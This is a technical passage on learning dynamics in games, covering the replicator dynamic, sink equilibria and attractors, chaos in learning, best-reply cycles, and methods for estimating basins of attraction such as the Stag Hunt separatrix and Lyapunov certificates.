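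The link between sinks and attractors starts from the fact that the replicator dynamic with separate players conserves volume. To see why, describe each player's strategy by the logarithms

zᵢ = ln xᵢ − ln x₁

for every action i other than the first. Under the replicator dynamic, zᵢ changes at the rate vᵢ − v₁. Both payoffs depend only on what the other players do, so a player's own coordinates have no effect on how fast they change. Every diagonal entry in the matrix of partial derivatives is therefore zero. The sum of the diagonal entries is the rate at which a small region of states expands or shrinks. Learning can stretch and bend a cloud of starting states, but it can't change the cloud's volume in these coordinates.

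An attractor in the interior of the strategy space would contradict this. A small region around it would have a finite volume, which would shrink as learning drew every state in the region towards the attractor. There is no contradiction at the boundary, because zᵢ goes to plus or minus infinity as a probability goes to zero, so a region that touches the boundary can have infinite volume.

The property depends on the learning rule and on who is learning. Suppose a single learner in self-play earns 1 if its copy picks the other action and 0 if both pick the same one. If x is the probability of the first action, then

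dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)

and x = 1/2 is an attractor in the interior. Volume conservation fails here because the learner's own strategy is also its opponent's. It also fails in Boltzmann Q-learning, where the entropy term adds −Tzᵢ to the rate of change of each coordinate. Volume then shrinks steadily, and fully mixed attractors become possible.

### Why every attractor contains a sink

A subgame is the smaller game that remains when each player keeps only some of its actions. Under the replicator dynamic, an action with probability zero stays at zero, so learners inside a subgame behave as if the other actions did not exist. Volume conservation therefore applies to each subgame separately, and no attractor can lie in the interior of a subgame with more than one profile. Every attractor must therefore contain at least one pure profile.

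Suppose an attractor contains a pure profile p, and an arrow leads from p to q. If the learners start extremely close to p on the line between the two profiles, where only one player mixes, the probability of that player's better action rises towards 1 and the state converges to q. The starting point lies in the attractor's basin, so q must belong to the attractor too. The same argument applies to every arrow out of q, so the attractor contains every profile that can be reached from p by following arrows, including at least one whole sink.

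Biggar and Shames proved this result in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph*. Since two attractors cannot overlap, a game cannot have more attractors than sinks. Before this proof, nobody knew whether the number of attractors was always finite.

The attractor also contains the sink's content. If it included the edges of a square of mixed profiles but left out part of the inside, some set inside the square would repel all its neighbours. With time reversed, that set would be an attractor in the interior. But reversing time in the replicator dynamic is equivalent to multiplying all payoffs by −1, and volume conservation rules out interior attractors in the resulting game too.

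Abbadi and colleagues extend part of the result to the whole follow-the-regularized-leader family under mild conditions on the regulariser. If a set of states is stable, no player can strictly gain by switching alone from a pure profile in the set to one outside it. They prove this by showing that if such a switch existed, the state would leave the neighbourhood of the set. The other players start with such large leads for their current actions that they hardly move, while the deviating player's running total for the better action overtakes its total for the old one.

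### Games in which the order of payoffs is enough

When a sink consists of all the profiles of a subgame, its content is an attractor regardless of the sizes of the payoffs. More generally, Abbadi and colleagues prove that in a game without ties, a subgame is asymptotically stable (both stable and attracting) exactly when no profitable change leads out of it. Ritzberger and Weibull showed in 1995 that such closed subgames are stable under the replicator dynamic.

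The reason is that each action outside the subgame earns less than each action inside it as long as the opponents stay inside. There are finitely many payoffs, so the difference is at least some positive number δ. If the opponents play outside actions with small enough probability, the difference is still at least δ/2. Under the replicator dynamic, the logarithm of the ratio between an outside and an inside probability then falls at a rate of at least δ/2, so the outside action's probability shrinks to zero exponentially.

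Both sinks of the Stag Hunt are closed subgames with a single profile. A game is weakly acyclic if some path of arrows leads from every profile to a pure Nash equilibrium. If such a game has no ties, all its sinks are single profiles, as in the Stag Hunt, and its replicator attractors are exactly its strict Nash equilibria. Potential games are weakly acyclic. Abbadi and colleagues also cite a result on games with many players, comparatively few actions and at least one pure Nash equilibrium. The share of these games that are weakly acyclic approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of players grows. The result describes typical games, and games designed for learning agents may not be typical.

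Zero-sum games have more complicated sinks, but the order of payoffs is still enough to find the attractor. Biggar and Shames (2023), in *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that every zero-sum game has one sink and one attractor, and that the attractor is the sink's content. It attracts every starting state in the interior. Their proof shows that the total probability of the profiles in the sink rises whenever the state is close to the content.

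Sinks that form a simple cycle, in which each profile has exactly one outgoing arrow, are also attractors. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) proves this for the replicator dynamic with any number of players. The result applies to the six segments of Shapley's game and would still apply if the gains along the cycle were unequal.

Knowing the attractor is not always enough to predict which strategies the players will end up using. In a three-by-three zero-sum game that Biggar and Shames describe, the sink contains every profile except (a, a), and the attractor is a large part of the boundary. If the payoffs at (a, c) change from 3 and −3 to 4 and −4, no arrow changes, so the attractor stays the same. But almost all learning ends in a smaller subgame inside the attractor, the one that supports the Nash equilibrium, which does change. Both players end up using only b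 and c before the payoff change, but afterwards the first player uses a and c instead.

The smaller subgame is not an attractor because learners can start arbitrarily close to it and still move far away before returning. Biggar and Papadimitriou show the same effect in a game where one player has two actions and the other has three. The third action always earns less than the second, so its probability goes to zero from every interior start. But if the second action is extremely rare at first, the third can become common before the second overtakes it. The preference graph includes this detour, so the whole strategy space is the only attractor, even though every interior run converges to a two-by-two subgame.

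### Local sources

These successes suggested that sinks and attractors might match exactly. Papadimitriou and Piliouras proposed the connection, and Biggar and Shames turned it into two conjectures, both of which Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) disproved. The weaker conjecture was that each attractor contains exactly one sink and each sink lies in an attractor. The stronger was that the attractors are exactly the contents of the sinks.

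The obstacle is a local source, a point in the content of a sink from which learners can drift out into mixed profiles that are not in the content. For a pure profile, a two-by-two subgame is enough. Suppose that profile a and its two neighbours belong to the sink, while the opposite corner p does not. Suppose also that both players gain by leaving a alone, but that both changes together lead to p, from which each would gain by changing back. Let all payoffs be 1 at the two neighbours and 0 at a and p. If the players leave a with probabilities x and y, then

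dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y)
dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x)

When x and y start equal, they stay equal and both rise to 1/2, where the players play p a quarter of the time. This happens however close to a they start, so any attracting set that contains a must also contain the point (1/2, 1/2), which is outside the sink's content.

The arrows don't show this route because each one represents a change by one player while the others keep their strategies fixed. In learning, both players change their strategies at the same time. If x and y differ slightly at the start, the state passes close to (1/2, 1/2) and then goes to one of the two neighbours, which are both in the sink. So in this subgame the learners usually leave the sink's content only temporarily.

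A local source can also be a mixed profile. The formal definition requires a subgame that is not contained in the sink's content. Within this subgame, the point must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with all payoffs multiplied by −1, and every action a player does not use at that point must earn strictly more in the original game than the actions the player does use. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that if a sink has a local source, the sink's content is not an attractor.

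### Two sinks in one attractor

A local source can also connect two sinks that no path of arrows connects. Biggar and Papadimitriou use a subgame with three players and two actions each, 0 and 1. Everyone earns 1 if an odd number of players choose action 1, and 0 otherwise. At (0, 0, 0), any single player gains by switching to 1. Once one player has switched, another switch would return all payoffs to 0, so no path of arrows in this subgame continues to (1, 1, 1).

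Suppose all three players choose action 1 with the same probability w. The replicator dynamic becomes

dw/dt = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)²

The right-hand side is never negative. A trajectory that starts just above w = 0 leads to w = 1/2, and one that starts just above 1/2 leads to 1. So any attracting set that contains (0, 0, 0) must contain the midpoint, and therefore also (1, 1, 1). The full game has additional actions whose arrows place these two profiles in different sinks. An attractor that contains one sink must contain the other, so the game has two sinks but only one attractor.

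This construction doesn't work in two-player games, because in those games a path of arrows always leads from a source to a sink. Biggar and Papadimitriou instead build a longer route, choosing payoffs so that trajectories pass from one sink to the other through three mixed equilibria of two-by-two subgames. Counting sinks can therefore overstate the number of attractors in two-player games too.

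### A sink that depends on the size of one payoff

Abbadi and colleagues (2026) found an unstable sink in a game with only three players and two actions each. The first player chooses front or back, the second left or right, and the third top or bottom. As long as the third player chooses top, the other two play a version of Matching Pennies. The third player's own payoffs are as follows:

| Choices of the first two players | Payoff of top | Payoff of bottom |
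|---|---|---|
| Front, left | 0 | 10 |
| Front, right | 0 | 0 |
| Back, left | 1 | 0 |
| Back, right | 1 | 0 |

No arrow leads into (back, left, bottom), and the other seven profiles form the game's only sink. If the mixed strategies are drawn as a cube, the content of this sink is the three faces that don't touch the (back, left, bottom) corner.

At the centre of the top face, the first two players choose each of their actions half of the time. Top then earns the third player 0.5 on average, and bottom earns 10/4 = 2.5, so even a tiny initial probability of bottom grows. The first two players stay close to the centre because Matching Pennies only makes them circle around it. When the probability of bottom reaches a fixed value s, the excluded profile has a probability of about s/4, and the state is well away from all three faces.

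This instability is harder to dismiss than the one in the two-by-two subgame, because Abbadi and colleagues start the learners with every action in use. Their proof also holds for all the follow-the-regularized-leader rules they study, whereas Biggar and Papadimitriou's proofs are for the replicator dynamic. The attractor containing the seven profiles is not the content of any set of pure profiles, so no list of profiles could describe it exactly.

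### Tests that use the sizes of the payoffs

To repair the prediction, both groups add up gains and losses. Take a profile β inside a candidate set H and a profile α outside it. For each player, compute what it would gain at β by switching alone to its action in α. Abbadi and colleagues call the sum of these gains the payoff flux:

Φ(β, α) = Σᵢ [uᵢ(αᵢ, β₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(β)]

Here uᵢ is player i's payoff and β₋ᵢ is what the other players do at β. The set H is resilient to aggregate deviations if Φ(β, α) ≤ 0 for every β in H and every α outside it. Some players may gain by moving towards an outside profile, but the others must lose at least as much in total.

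The flux matters because it determines how the probability of a profile changes under the replicator dynamic. Write p(α) for the probability that the players jointly choose α, and let W be the total probability of all profiles outside H. Then

dW/dt = Σ p(α) p(β) Φ(β, α)

where α runs over the outside profiles and β runs over all profiles. Near the content of H, W is small, and the terms in which β is also outside are of order W². The remaining terms are zero or negative if H is resilient. Abbadi and colleagues prove that if, in addition, no arrow leaves H, enough of these terms are strictly negative to make W shrink. The content of H then attracts all nearby states, and if H is a sink, its content is an attractor. If every flux is strictly negative, the conclusion also holds for other learning rules in the family whose regularisers keep every action in use.

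Checking a given set takes a number of steps proportional to the number of players times the number of pairs with one profile inside the set and one outside it. This takes more steps than finding the sinks, but the number is still polynomial in the size of the payoff table.

For two players, Biggar and Papadimitriou's condition, pseudoconvexity, requires fewer comparisons. It concerns only cavities, which are two-by-two subgames with exactly three profiles in the sink. Let α be the profile outside the sink and w the opposite corner. The cavity is pseudoconvex if

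[u₁(α₁, w₂) − u₁(w)] + [u₂(w₁, α₂) − u₂(w)] ≤ 0

This sum is Φ(w, α), so pseudoconvexity is the resilience condition applied only to cavities. If every cavity of a sink satisfies this condition, the sink's content is an attractor of the replicator dynamic. The other two-by-two subgames cannot cause an escape. A subgame with two of its four profiles in the sink never increases W, and a subgame with only one contributes a term of order W².

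Shapley's game satisfies both conditions. With α = (A, A) and w = (B, C), the first player's payoff would drop from 2 to 1 if only the first player switched to A, and the second player's would rise from 1 to 2 if only the second switched, so the changes sum to zero. In the two-by-two subgame with payoffs of 0 and 1 above, each player gains 1 by leaving a, so the sum is 2 and the cavity fails the test.

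Neither resilience nor pseudoconvexity is necessary for stability. Abbadi and colleagues give a two-player game with a closed subgame in which one player would lose 3 and the other would gain 5 by moving towards a certain outside profile. The flux is 2, so the subgame is not resilient. It is still asymptotically stable because the player who gains 5 uses an action already in the subgame, and only the losing move would lead out. The subgame is pseudoconvex because subgames have no cavities. But a simple cycle with unequal gains is an attractor even though it can fail to be pseudoconvex.

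A failed test therefore leaves the question open unless someone finds a local source. Biggar and Papadimitriou ask whether a local source must exist for every sink whose content is not an attractor, and Abbadi and colleagues treat this as a conjecture. The three-player game above disproves a stronger version, which requires the local source to be a pure profile. But the centre of the game's top face is a mixed local source, so the original conjecture remains open. A proof would not by itself provide a fast way to find local sources, or to work out which mixed profiles to add to a sink to obtain the attractor.

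### Rewards with the same order and different outcomes

The three-player game also shows how much one reward can matter. The flux from (front, left, top) to the excluded profile is 9, because the first player would lose 1 and the third would gain 10. Lowering the payoff of 10 to 1 doesn't change the preference graph, because the third player still prefers bottom at that profile, but it reduces the flux to 0. None of the other six fluxes is positive, so the sink is now resilient, and its content is an attractor. At the centre of the top face, the third player now earns 0.5 from top and 0.25 from bottom, so a third player who strays from top returns to it.

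When the payoff is between 1 and 2, the sink is not resilient, but the centre of the top face is not a local source either. When the payoff is above 2, the centre repels the third player and the sink's content is unstable. A designer who checked only that each agent ranked the outcomes in the intended order would miss these differences.

Under the replicator dynamic, multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes only the speed of learning. Changing some gaps between rewards more than others can also change where the learners end up. Abbadi and colleagues illustrate this with four games that have the same preference graph and differ in a single payoff. In all four, the only attractor is the whole strategy space, but the learners end up on different faces of it. Abbadi and colleagues note that this is relevant to preference learning and reward specification, where a designer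 starts from a ranking of outcomes and chooses numbers to represent it. The choice of numbers can determine what the agents learn to do, even if every choice preserves the ranking.

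## When learning cycles or becomes chaotic

Under the replicator dynamic with separate players, a single strategy profile is an attractor if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium. Many games have no strict Nash equilibrium, so their learners have no resting point that attracts them. The preference graph can still help locate a larger attractor, but it doesn't show the path learners take inside it, which may be a regular loop or chaotic.

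### Loops in zero-sum games

In Matching Pennies, let the winner earn 1 and the loser −1. If the first player shows heads with probability x and the second with probability y, the replicator dynamic is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4y − 2)
dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2 − 4x)

The players' strategies circle the equilibrium, and the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant. The rate of change of its logarithm is (1 − 2x)(4y − 2) from the first player plus (1 − 2y)(2 − 4x) from the second, and the two terms cancel. A run that starts at (0.5, 0.9) has a product of 0.0225. It passes through (0.9, 0.5), (0.5, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5) and returns to its start. The product at the equilibrium is 0.0625, so the run never reaches it. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* plots such loops for Matching Pennies and for a zero-sum game whose equilibrium is off-centre.

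Larger zero-sum games behave similarly if they have an equilibrium that uses every action. As in rock-paper-scissors, the sum of the players' Kullback-Leibler divergences stays constant, which keeps the state away from the boundary. Because the dynamic also conserves volume, almost every trajectory repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its start, a property called Poincaré recurrence.

The time average does reach the equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, ln(x/(1 − x)) changes at the rate 4y − 2. It returns to its starting value after a full loop, so 4y − 2 averages zero over the loop and y averages 1/2. By the same argument, x averages 1/2. The first player's payoff, (2x − 1)(2y − 1), also averages zero, its equilibrium value. But a training run outputs its final policy, which in the run above could show heads 90% of the time.

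### What discrete steps change

Multiplicative weights with a fixed step size η turns these loops into outward spirals. In the coordinates ln(x/(1 − x)) and ln(y/(1 − y)), each loop is a closed curve that bulges outwards everywhere. Each update moves the state in a straight line along the tangent to its current loop, which puts it on a larger loop. Near the equilibrium, the state's distance from it is multiplied by about exp(πη) per lap, an increase of 37% for η = 0.1 and 3% for η = 0.01.

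Biggar and Shames recount that algorithms with a regret guarantee typically shrink their steps over time, and that their average play then still approaches equilibrium in zero-sum games. With fixed steps, average play in other games may not approach equilibrium. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* finds that even learners with strongly aligned interests can behave chaotically and keep failing to coordinate. Their regret can be large, and even their average performance is worse than at equilibrium.

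### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Chaos can also occur when learning is continuous rather than in discrete steps. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) simulated two replicator learners playing rock-paper-scissors. A win scores 1 and a loss −1, while a tie gives the first player ε and the second −ε, so the game is zero-sum. With ε = 0, the learners follow regular, nearly repeating paths. With ε = 0.25 or 0.5, some starting states still lead to regular paths, but others lead to chaos.

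Starts that lead to chaos are finely mixed with starts that lead to regular motion. Sato and colleagues report how fast small errors grow from five nearly identical starts, in which the first player chooses paper 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% or 5% of the time. At ε = 0.25 the first three are chaotic and the last two regular, and at ε = 0.5 only the last is regular. Arbitrarily close to any chaotic path there is a regular one, so measuring the starting state cannot show which kind a run will follow. The preference graph doesn't help either, because a tie always scores more than a loss and less than a win when ε is between −1 and 1, so the graph is the same throughout that range.

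This chaos has no attractor in the interior, because the dynamic conserves volume. If the two tie payoffs don't sum to zero, the game is no longer zero-sum and play approaches the boundary. If the sum is negative, the players cycle through the pure strategies and stay near each one for longer and longer. If it is positive, the stays also lengthen on average, but irregularly.

### How fast a measurement error grows

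Take two runs whose starting states are a tiny distance d₀ apart. The largest Lyapunov exponent λ is the long-run average rate at which the logarithm of that distance grows, so after time t the distance is roughly

d(t) ≈ d₀ exp(λt)

A system with d dimensions has d Lyapunov exponents, one for each independent direction of stretching or shrinking. Bounded motion with a positive exponent is chaotic. The replicator dynamic can be chaotic even though it conserves volume, because shrinking in one direction offsets stretching in another. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the four exponents sum to zero.

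The largest exponent that Sato and colleagues report is 0.0616, at ε = 0.5. Suppose we know the starting probabilities to within 0.001 and a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 0.1. The error must grow a hundredfold, which takes ln(100)/0.0616, or about 75 units of time. At a learning rate of 0.01, that is 7,500 updates. Measuring the starting probabilities a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 112 units. In Matching Pennies, by contrast, two neighbouring runs drift apart only because their loops take slightly different times, so the error grows in proportion to time, and the same gain in precision makes the forecast last about a thousand times longer.

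### What stays predictable

Even in the most chaotic of these runs, the product of the six action probabilities stays constant. Because it starts at about 0.0000766, no action's probability ever falls below 0.8% or rises above about 90%. Each action's long-run average probability is 1/3, and each player's average payoff equals its equilibrium payoff. Sato and colleagues note that a risk-averse player would prefer the equilibrium, because payoffs on individual steps vary less there.

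These exact constraints come from the zero-sum structure and perfect memory. If agents gradually forget old rewards, as in Boltzmann Q-learning, the interior can contain attractors, and *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* finds both limit cycles and chaos. On a chaotic attractor, long runs from different starts typically spend the same share of time in each region, so a long simulation can estimate these shares but can't predict the state at a given update.

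Learning can be chaotic even in small games when players update in discrete steps. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds low-dimensional chaos in games with only two actions per player. The discrete steps matter because two probabilities can't behave chaotically in continuous time, where their paths in a plane can't cross.

### Random games with many actions

Sometimes it is enough to predict whether learning in a given kind of game will settle at all. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied this using random payoff tables for two players with 50 actions each, which gives a state space of 98 dimensions. The correlation Γ between the players' payoffs ranged from −1 (zero-sum) to 0 (unrelated).

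Each player kept a running total for every action, reduced it by a fraction α at each update, and chose actions by softmax with intensity β. In continuous time, this becomes the simpler Boltzmann Q-learning equation with temperature T = α/β, so a longer memory (smaller α) acts like a lower temperature. Galla and Farmer set β to 0.01, averaged over at least ten payoff tables per setting, and used Lyapunov exponents to measure the dimension of each attractor.

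Learning converged to a fixed point when the game was close to zero-sum and memories were short. It was unstable when the players' payoffs were nearly uncorrelated and memories were long, with limit cycles in some games and chaos in others. The highest-dimensional chaos occurred with long memories and a payoff correlation of about −0.6, and Galla and Farmer say they do not understand why. In one such run, the probability of an action fell as low as 10⁻⁷² between periods when it was played often. When payoffs were positively correlated and memories were long, there were many stable fixed points, and the starting state determined which one learning reached.

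The dimension matters because an observer can forecast behavior on a low-dimensional attractor by finding similar moments in past data. In high dimensions, close matches are too rare for this to work. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are "inherently unlearnable", meaning that any learning algorithm would produce high-dimensional chaos in them. Their simulations cannot establish this because they used only one family of algorithms.

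### More players

In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) extended the map to p players. They simulated games with two, three, four and five players, who had 50, 12, 6 and 4 actions each, respectively, using 500 random starts for each setting. They counted a run as settled if every probability varied by less than 1% over 10,000 steps, and as chaotic if it had reached neither a fixed point nor a cycle after 500,000 steps. This rule can misclassify runs that wander for a long time before suddenly settling.

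For large games, they also calculated where a unique stable fixed point disappears. With unrelated payoffs, the boundary is at

α/β = √(e(p − 1))

which is 1.65 for two players and 3.30 for five. Learning is unstable below it. In two-player zero-sum games, any memory loss at all stabilises learning. With three or more players, chaos persists over a range of memory-loss rates even if payoffs sum to zero. The calculated boundary fitted the simulations well for two players with 50 actions. For five players with 4 actions, it predicted instability in some settings where the simulated learners settled.

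Sanders and colleagues conclude that chaos is the norm in complicated games with many players. That conclusion depends on how they scale β. With more players, each action's payoff is averaged over more combinations of opponents' actions, so payoffs differ less between actions. To compensate, they raise the actual intensity of choice in proportion to √(Nᵖ⁻¹), where N is the number of actions. Without this scaling, the boundary for 50 actions falls from 0.23 with two players to 0.047 with three. Adding players therefore makes learning less stable only if the learners also become more sensitive to small payoff differences.

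### Best-reply cycles

A best reply is the action that earns the most against a given action of the opponent. If two players take turns switching to their best replies, they reach either a pure Nash equilibrium or a cycle. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2019), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, used the size of the cycles relative to the number of equilibria to predict how often learning fails to converge. The calculation uses even less information than the preference graph, because it ignores every improvement except the best one.

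They tested the measure on six algorithms: reinforcement learning, fictitious play, replicator dynamics, level-k learning, and experience-weighted attraction (the rule Galla and Farmer used) with and without noise. For each algorithm, the measure explained at least 78% of the variation in how often learning failed to converge. Fictitious play departed from the general pattern in competitive games, where it often reaches mixed equilibria that the measure leaves out.

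Pangallo and colleagues find that about 85% of games have no best-reply cycle when each player has two actions and the players' payoffs are unrelated, but only 2.7% have none when each player has ten actions and the payoffs have a correlation of −0.7. They also find that small random changes to a potential game, where most learning rules converge, disproportionately increase non-convergence. A designer who adds small extra rewards to a convergent game therefore can't assume the effect on learning will be small.

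### Designed tasks are not random games

Galla and Farmer argue that their map predicts the behaviour of any complicated two-player game, because the random ensemble could produce any payoff table. But some of those tables may be very atypical. Suppose each player's payoff is the sum of one number for its own action and another for the opponent's action, all drawn independently. The two players' payoffs are then nearly uncorrelated, so with long memories the map predicts instability. Yet each player has one action that is best whatever the opponent does, and always settles on it.

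Pangallo and colleagues recall a similar problem in ecology. Robert May showed that random ecosystems become less stable as they grow, yet many large real ecosystems have lasted a long time. Ecologists therefore looked for what makes real ecosystems unusual, and one later study identified a structural property that restores stability.

Designed training tasks probably differ from random tables, because similar actions tend to have similar payoffs and designers often choose rewards that align the agents' interests. Random tables therefore provide a baseline when little else is known about a task. For a particular task, computing the best-reply cycles from its payoffs is safer than relying on its size and correlation alone.

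### Testing whether a cycle is stable

For a known game, one can test a proposed cycle directly. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* starts with best-response dynamics, in which each player keeps a running payoff total for every action and plays the action with the highest total. Play stays at one pure profile until some player's total for another action catches up. The sequence of profiles follows the arrows of the preference graph, so any repeating sequence is a closed walk in that graph.

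While play stays at a profile p, all totals grow at constant rates. The totals at the next switch are therefore a linear function of the current totals w, given by the matrix

M = I + u(p)cᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, u(p) lists each action's payoff at p, and cᵀw is the time until the switch, which is the current action's lead divided by the rate at which that lead shrinks. Multiplying the matrices for all the arrows in the walk gives the Poincaré matrix, which maps the totals at the start of a lap to those at the end.

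The walk is stable if a whole region of starting states follows it and approaches the same limiting pattern. This happens if the matrix has a real eigenvalue larger in absolute value than all the others, and if a lap started from the corresponding eigenvector follows the walk and spends a positive time at each profile. That eigenvalue is then greater than 1. The result also holds for the replicator dynamic, because softmax puts almost all the probability on the leading action once the totals are far apart.

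In Shapley's game with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, the six-profile cycle passes. Each stay at a profile lasts twice the previous stay plus the sum of the two before it. The stays soon grow by a factor of 2.55 each, so the eigenvalue for a lap of six is about 273. At this rate, if the first stay lasts one unit of time, the players switch only 15 times in the first million units. Someone watching a training run of ordinary length could easily mistake this cycle for convergence to a pure profile.

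The time average of play keeps moving here, because the latest stay at a profile always takes up about 61% of all the time so far. But the players do better on the cycle than at the equilibrium, with a combined payoff of 3 at every profile on the cycle, compared with 2 when both mix evenly. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* discusses a family of three-player games in which the payoffs on a cycle can be arbitrarily higher than at the Nash equilibrium.

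Each pass through the four-profile cycle of Matching Pennies returns the totals exactly to their starting values, so the cycle's largest eigenvalues have magnitude 1 and it fails the test.

The test also helps explain why a cycle that is a sink equilibrium is always an attractor of the replicator dynamic. At each profile in such a cycle, only one player can gain by switching, and only by switching to one particular action, so the order of switches is fixed. For cycles longer than four profiles, the proof shows that successive stays near the profiles must keep getting longer, which gives the required eigenvalue. Other stable cycles may attract a region of interior starting points without being attractors, because they can fail to attract nearby starting points where some actions have zero probability. Abbadi and colleagues note that nobody has extended the theorem on cyclic sinks to more general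 learning dynamics.

The test takes polynomial time, but someone must first propose a walk to check. A stable walk may visit the same profile several times per lap, and there is no known bound on its length in terms of the game's size. It is an open question whether an efficient algorithm can find a stable cycle or determine that a game has none.

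## Which attractor a training run reaches

Without noise, the probability of an outcome is the probability that learning starts in its basin. If ρ is the density of starting states and B is the basin of one attractor, then

P(B) = ∫ ρ(x) dx, taken over B

A designer usually knows ρ, because the training code sets the initial policies. The basin is much harder to find.

### The Stag Hunt with two learners

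Suppose each hunter in the Stag Hunt now has its own learner. The first hunts stag with probability x and the second with probability y. Stag earns the first hunter 4y on average and hare earns 3, so the replicator dynamic is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4y − 3)
dy/dt = y(1 − y)(4x − 3)

The attractors are again all-stag and all-hare. The point (0.75, 0.75) is a saddle, a fixed point that attracts learners along one direction and repels them along another. The separatrix consists of the starting points that lead to the saddle.

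Dividing one equation by the other eliminates time:

(4y − 3)/(y(1 − y)) dy = (4x − 3)/(x(1 − x)) dx

The right-hand side equals (1/(1 − x) − 3/x) dx, whose integral is −ln(x³(1 − x)), and the left-hand side has the same form in y. The ratio of x³(1 − x) to y³(1 − y) therefore never changes during learning. At the saddle it is 1, so the separatrix must satisfy

x³(1 − x) = y³(1 − y)

One solution is the diagonal x = y, along which two identical learners move away from the saddle as the single shared learner did. The other is the separatrix, a curve from (0, 1) through the saddle to (1, 0). If the first hunter starts at 0.5, the second must start above 0.92 for the pair to reach stag.

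To measure the basins, divide the equation by x − y, which removes the diagonal, and switch to polar coordinates. The separatrix is then at a distance

r = (1 + sin θ cos θ)/(sin θ + cos θ)

from the all-hare corner. Numerically integrating r²/2 from 0 to 90 degrees gives an area of 0.839 for the hare basin, which matches the exact value, 1/4 + 3π/16. Stag's basin is the remaining 16.1% of the square, compared with 25% for one shared learner.

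The difference comes from mismatched starts, which a shared learner cannot have. If starts are spread evenly, both hunters start above 0.75 in 6.25% of cases, which all lead to stag, and both start below it in 56.25%, which all lead to hare. In the other 37.5%, one hunter starts above and one below, and only about a quarter of these reach stag.

The probability of reaching stag also depends on the starting distribution, even when the basins stay the same. If each hunter's starting value is drawn uniformly from between 0.5 and 1, the probability rises from 16% to about 56%. The learning rule matters too. With the same payoffs, if each hunter follows the slope of its own payoff, 4y − 3 or 4x − 3, and the probabilities are kept between 0 and 1, the separatrix is the straight line x + y = 1.5 and stag's basin shrinks to 12.5%.

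### Simulations and grids

In most games, the separatrix can't be written down as a formula. The simplest alternative is to simulate learning from many starting points and count how many runs end at each attractor. If the starting points are random, the sampling error in the estimated probabilities depends on the number of runs, not the number of dimensions. But the runs can miss a small basin, and a run that starts close to a separatrix may look settled long before it is.

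Conley-Morse methods cover every starting point by dividing the state space into cells. For each cell, a program computes a region guaranteed to contain every state that learning can reach from it in a short time, then draws an arrow from the cell to every cell the region touches. The result is a directed graph like the preference graph, except that its nodes are regions of mixed strategies. Cycles in the graph show where recurrent behaviour may occur, and a strongly connected group of cells that no arrow leaves must contain an attractor. If every path from a cell ends in the same such group, all the states in the cell lead there.

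Some cells remain undecided because paths starting in them lead to more than one group. In the two-learner Stag Hunt, the separatrix passes through about 200 of the 10,000 cells in a 100-by-100 grid. Those cells contain starting points that lead to each attractor, so at least about 2% of the square stays undecided. Finer cells reduce this share but require more computation.

The computation required also grows exponentially with dimension, because k divisions along each of d axes produce kᵈ cells. With 100 divisions per axis, two learners in rock-paper-scissors, which have a four-dimensional state, need 100 million cells. Two players who each choose a probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round have an eight-dimensional state and need 10¹⁶. Galla and Farmer's 98-dimensional games would need 10¹⁹⁶. A small neural network with a thousand weights would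 need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cells even with two divisions per axis, which is too many to compute.

### Certified regions

A certificate replaces the grid with a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that is zero at the equilibrium, positive around it, and decreasing along trajectories. If V decreases everywhere in the region where V ≤ c, except at the equilibrium, then learners that start in this region never leave it and converge to the equilibrium, so the whole region belongs to the basin.

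*Agentic Markets* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) applies this method to the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players choose between opera and football and earn nothing if they choose differently. If both choose opera, the first player earns 3 and the second earns 2, and the payoffs are reversed if both choose football. The learners use projected gradient ascent. Each takes a small step in the direction that increases its own payoff fastest and, if the step leaves the set of valid strategies, moves to the nearest valid one. For V, the paper uses the squared distance from the equilibrium where both choose opera.

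They certify the region where V, the squared distance from the corner where both players choose opera, is at most c = 0.8, counting both probabilities of each player. In terms of the two probabilities of choosing opera, this region is a quarter-circle of radius 0.63 around (1, 1), which covers about 31% of the square. The true basin covers 50%, since the separatrix is the line on which the two probabilities sum to 1. With this V, no choice of c can certify more than about 39% of the square, because a larger quarter-circle would cross that line.

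It isn't enough for V to decrease at the starting state. Suppose the first player chooses opera with probability 0.05 and the second with probability 0.9. Their distance from the opera equilibrium falls at first, because the first player quickly moves towards opera. But the second moves towards football even faster, and both end up choosing football.

The choice of V can matter even more. Bichler and colleagues construct a "spiral game" in which the squared distance to a stable equilibrium increases at some points arbitrarily close to it, so the squared distance certifies nothing. The function x₁² + 2x₂², which weights the second player's coordinate twice as heavily, never increases near the equilibrium. If both strategies are limited to values between −1 and 1, this function certifies an ellipse covering about 56% of the square. There is no general method for finding a good function, but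 in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the squared distance certifies the entire strategy space.

### Local guarantees for noisy learners

*On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) proves a local guarantee for policy-gradient methods in games with states, using the squared distance in a similar way. A Nash equilibrium is stable in the paper's sense if, at every nearby joint policy, following the players' gradients would reduce the distance to it. Learning that starts close enough to a stable equilibrium converges to it with probability at least 1 − δ, and the designer can make δ as small as desired by using small enough steps that shrink at a suitable rate. The result covers learners that see only their own rewards and estimate gradients from them, provided they explore enough.

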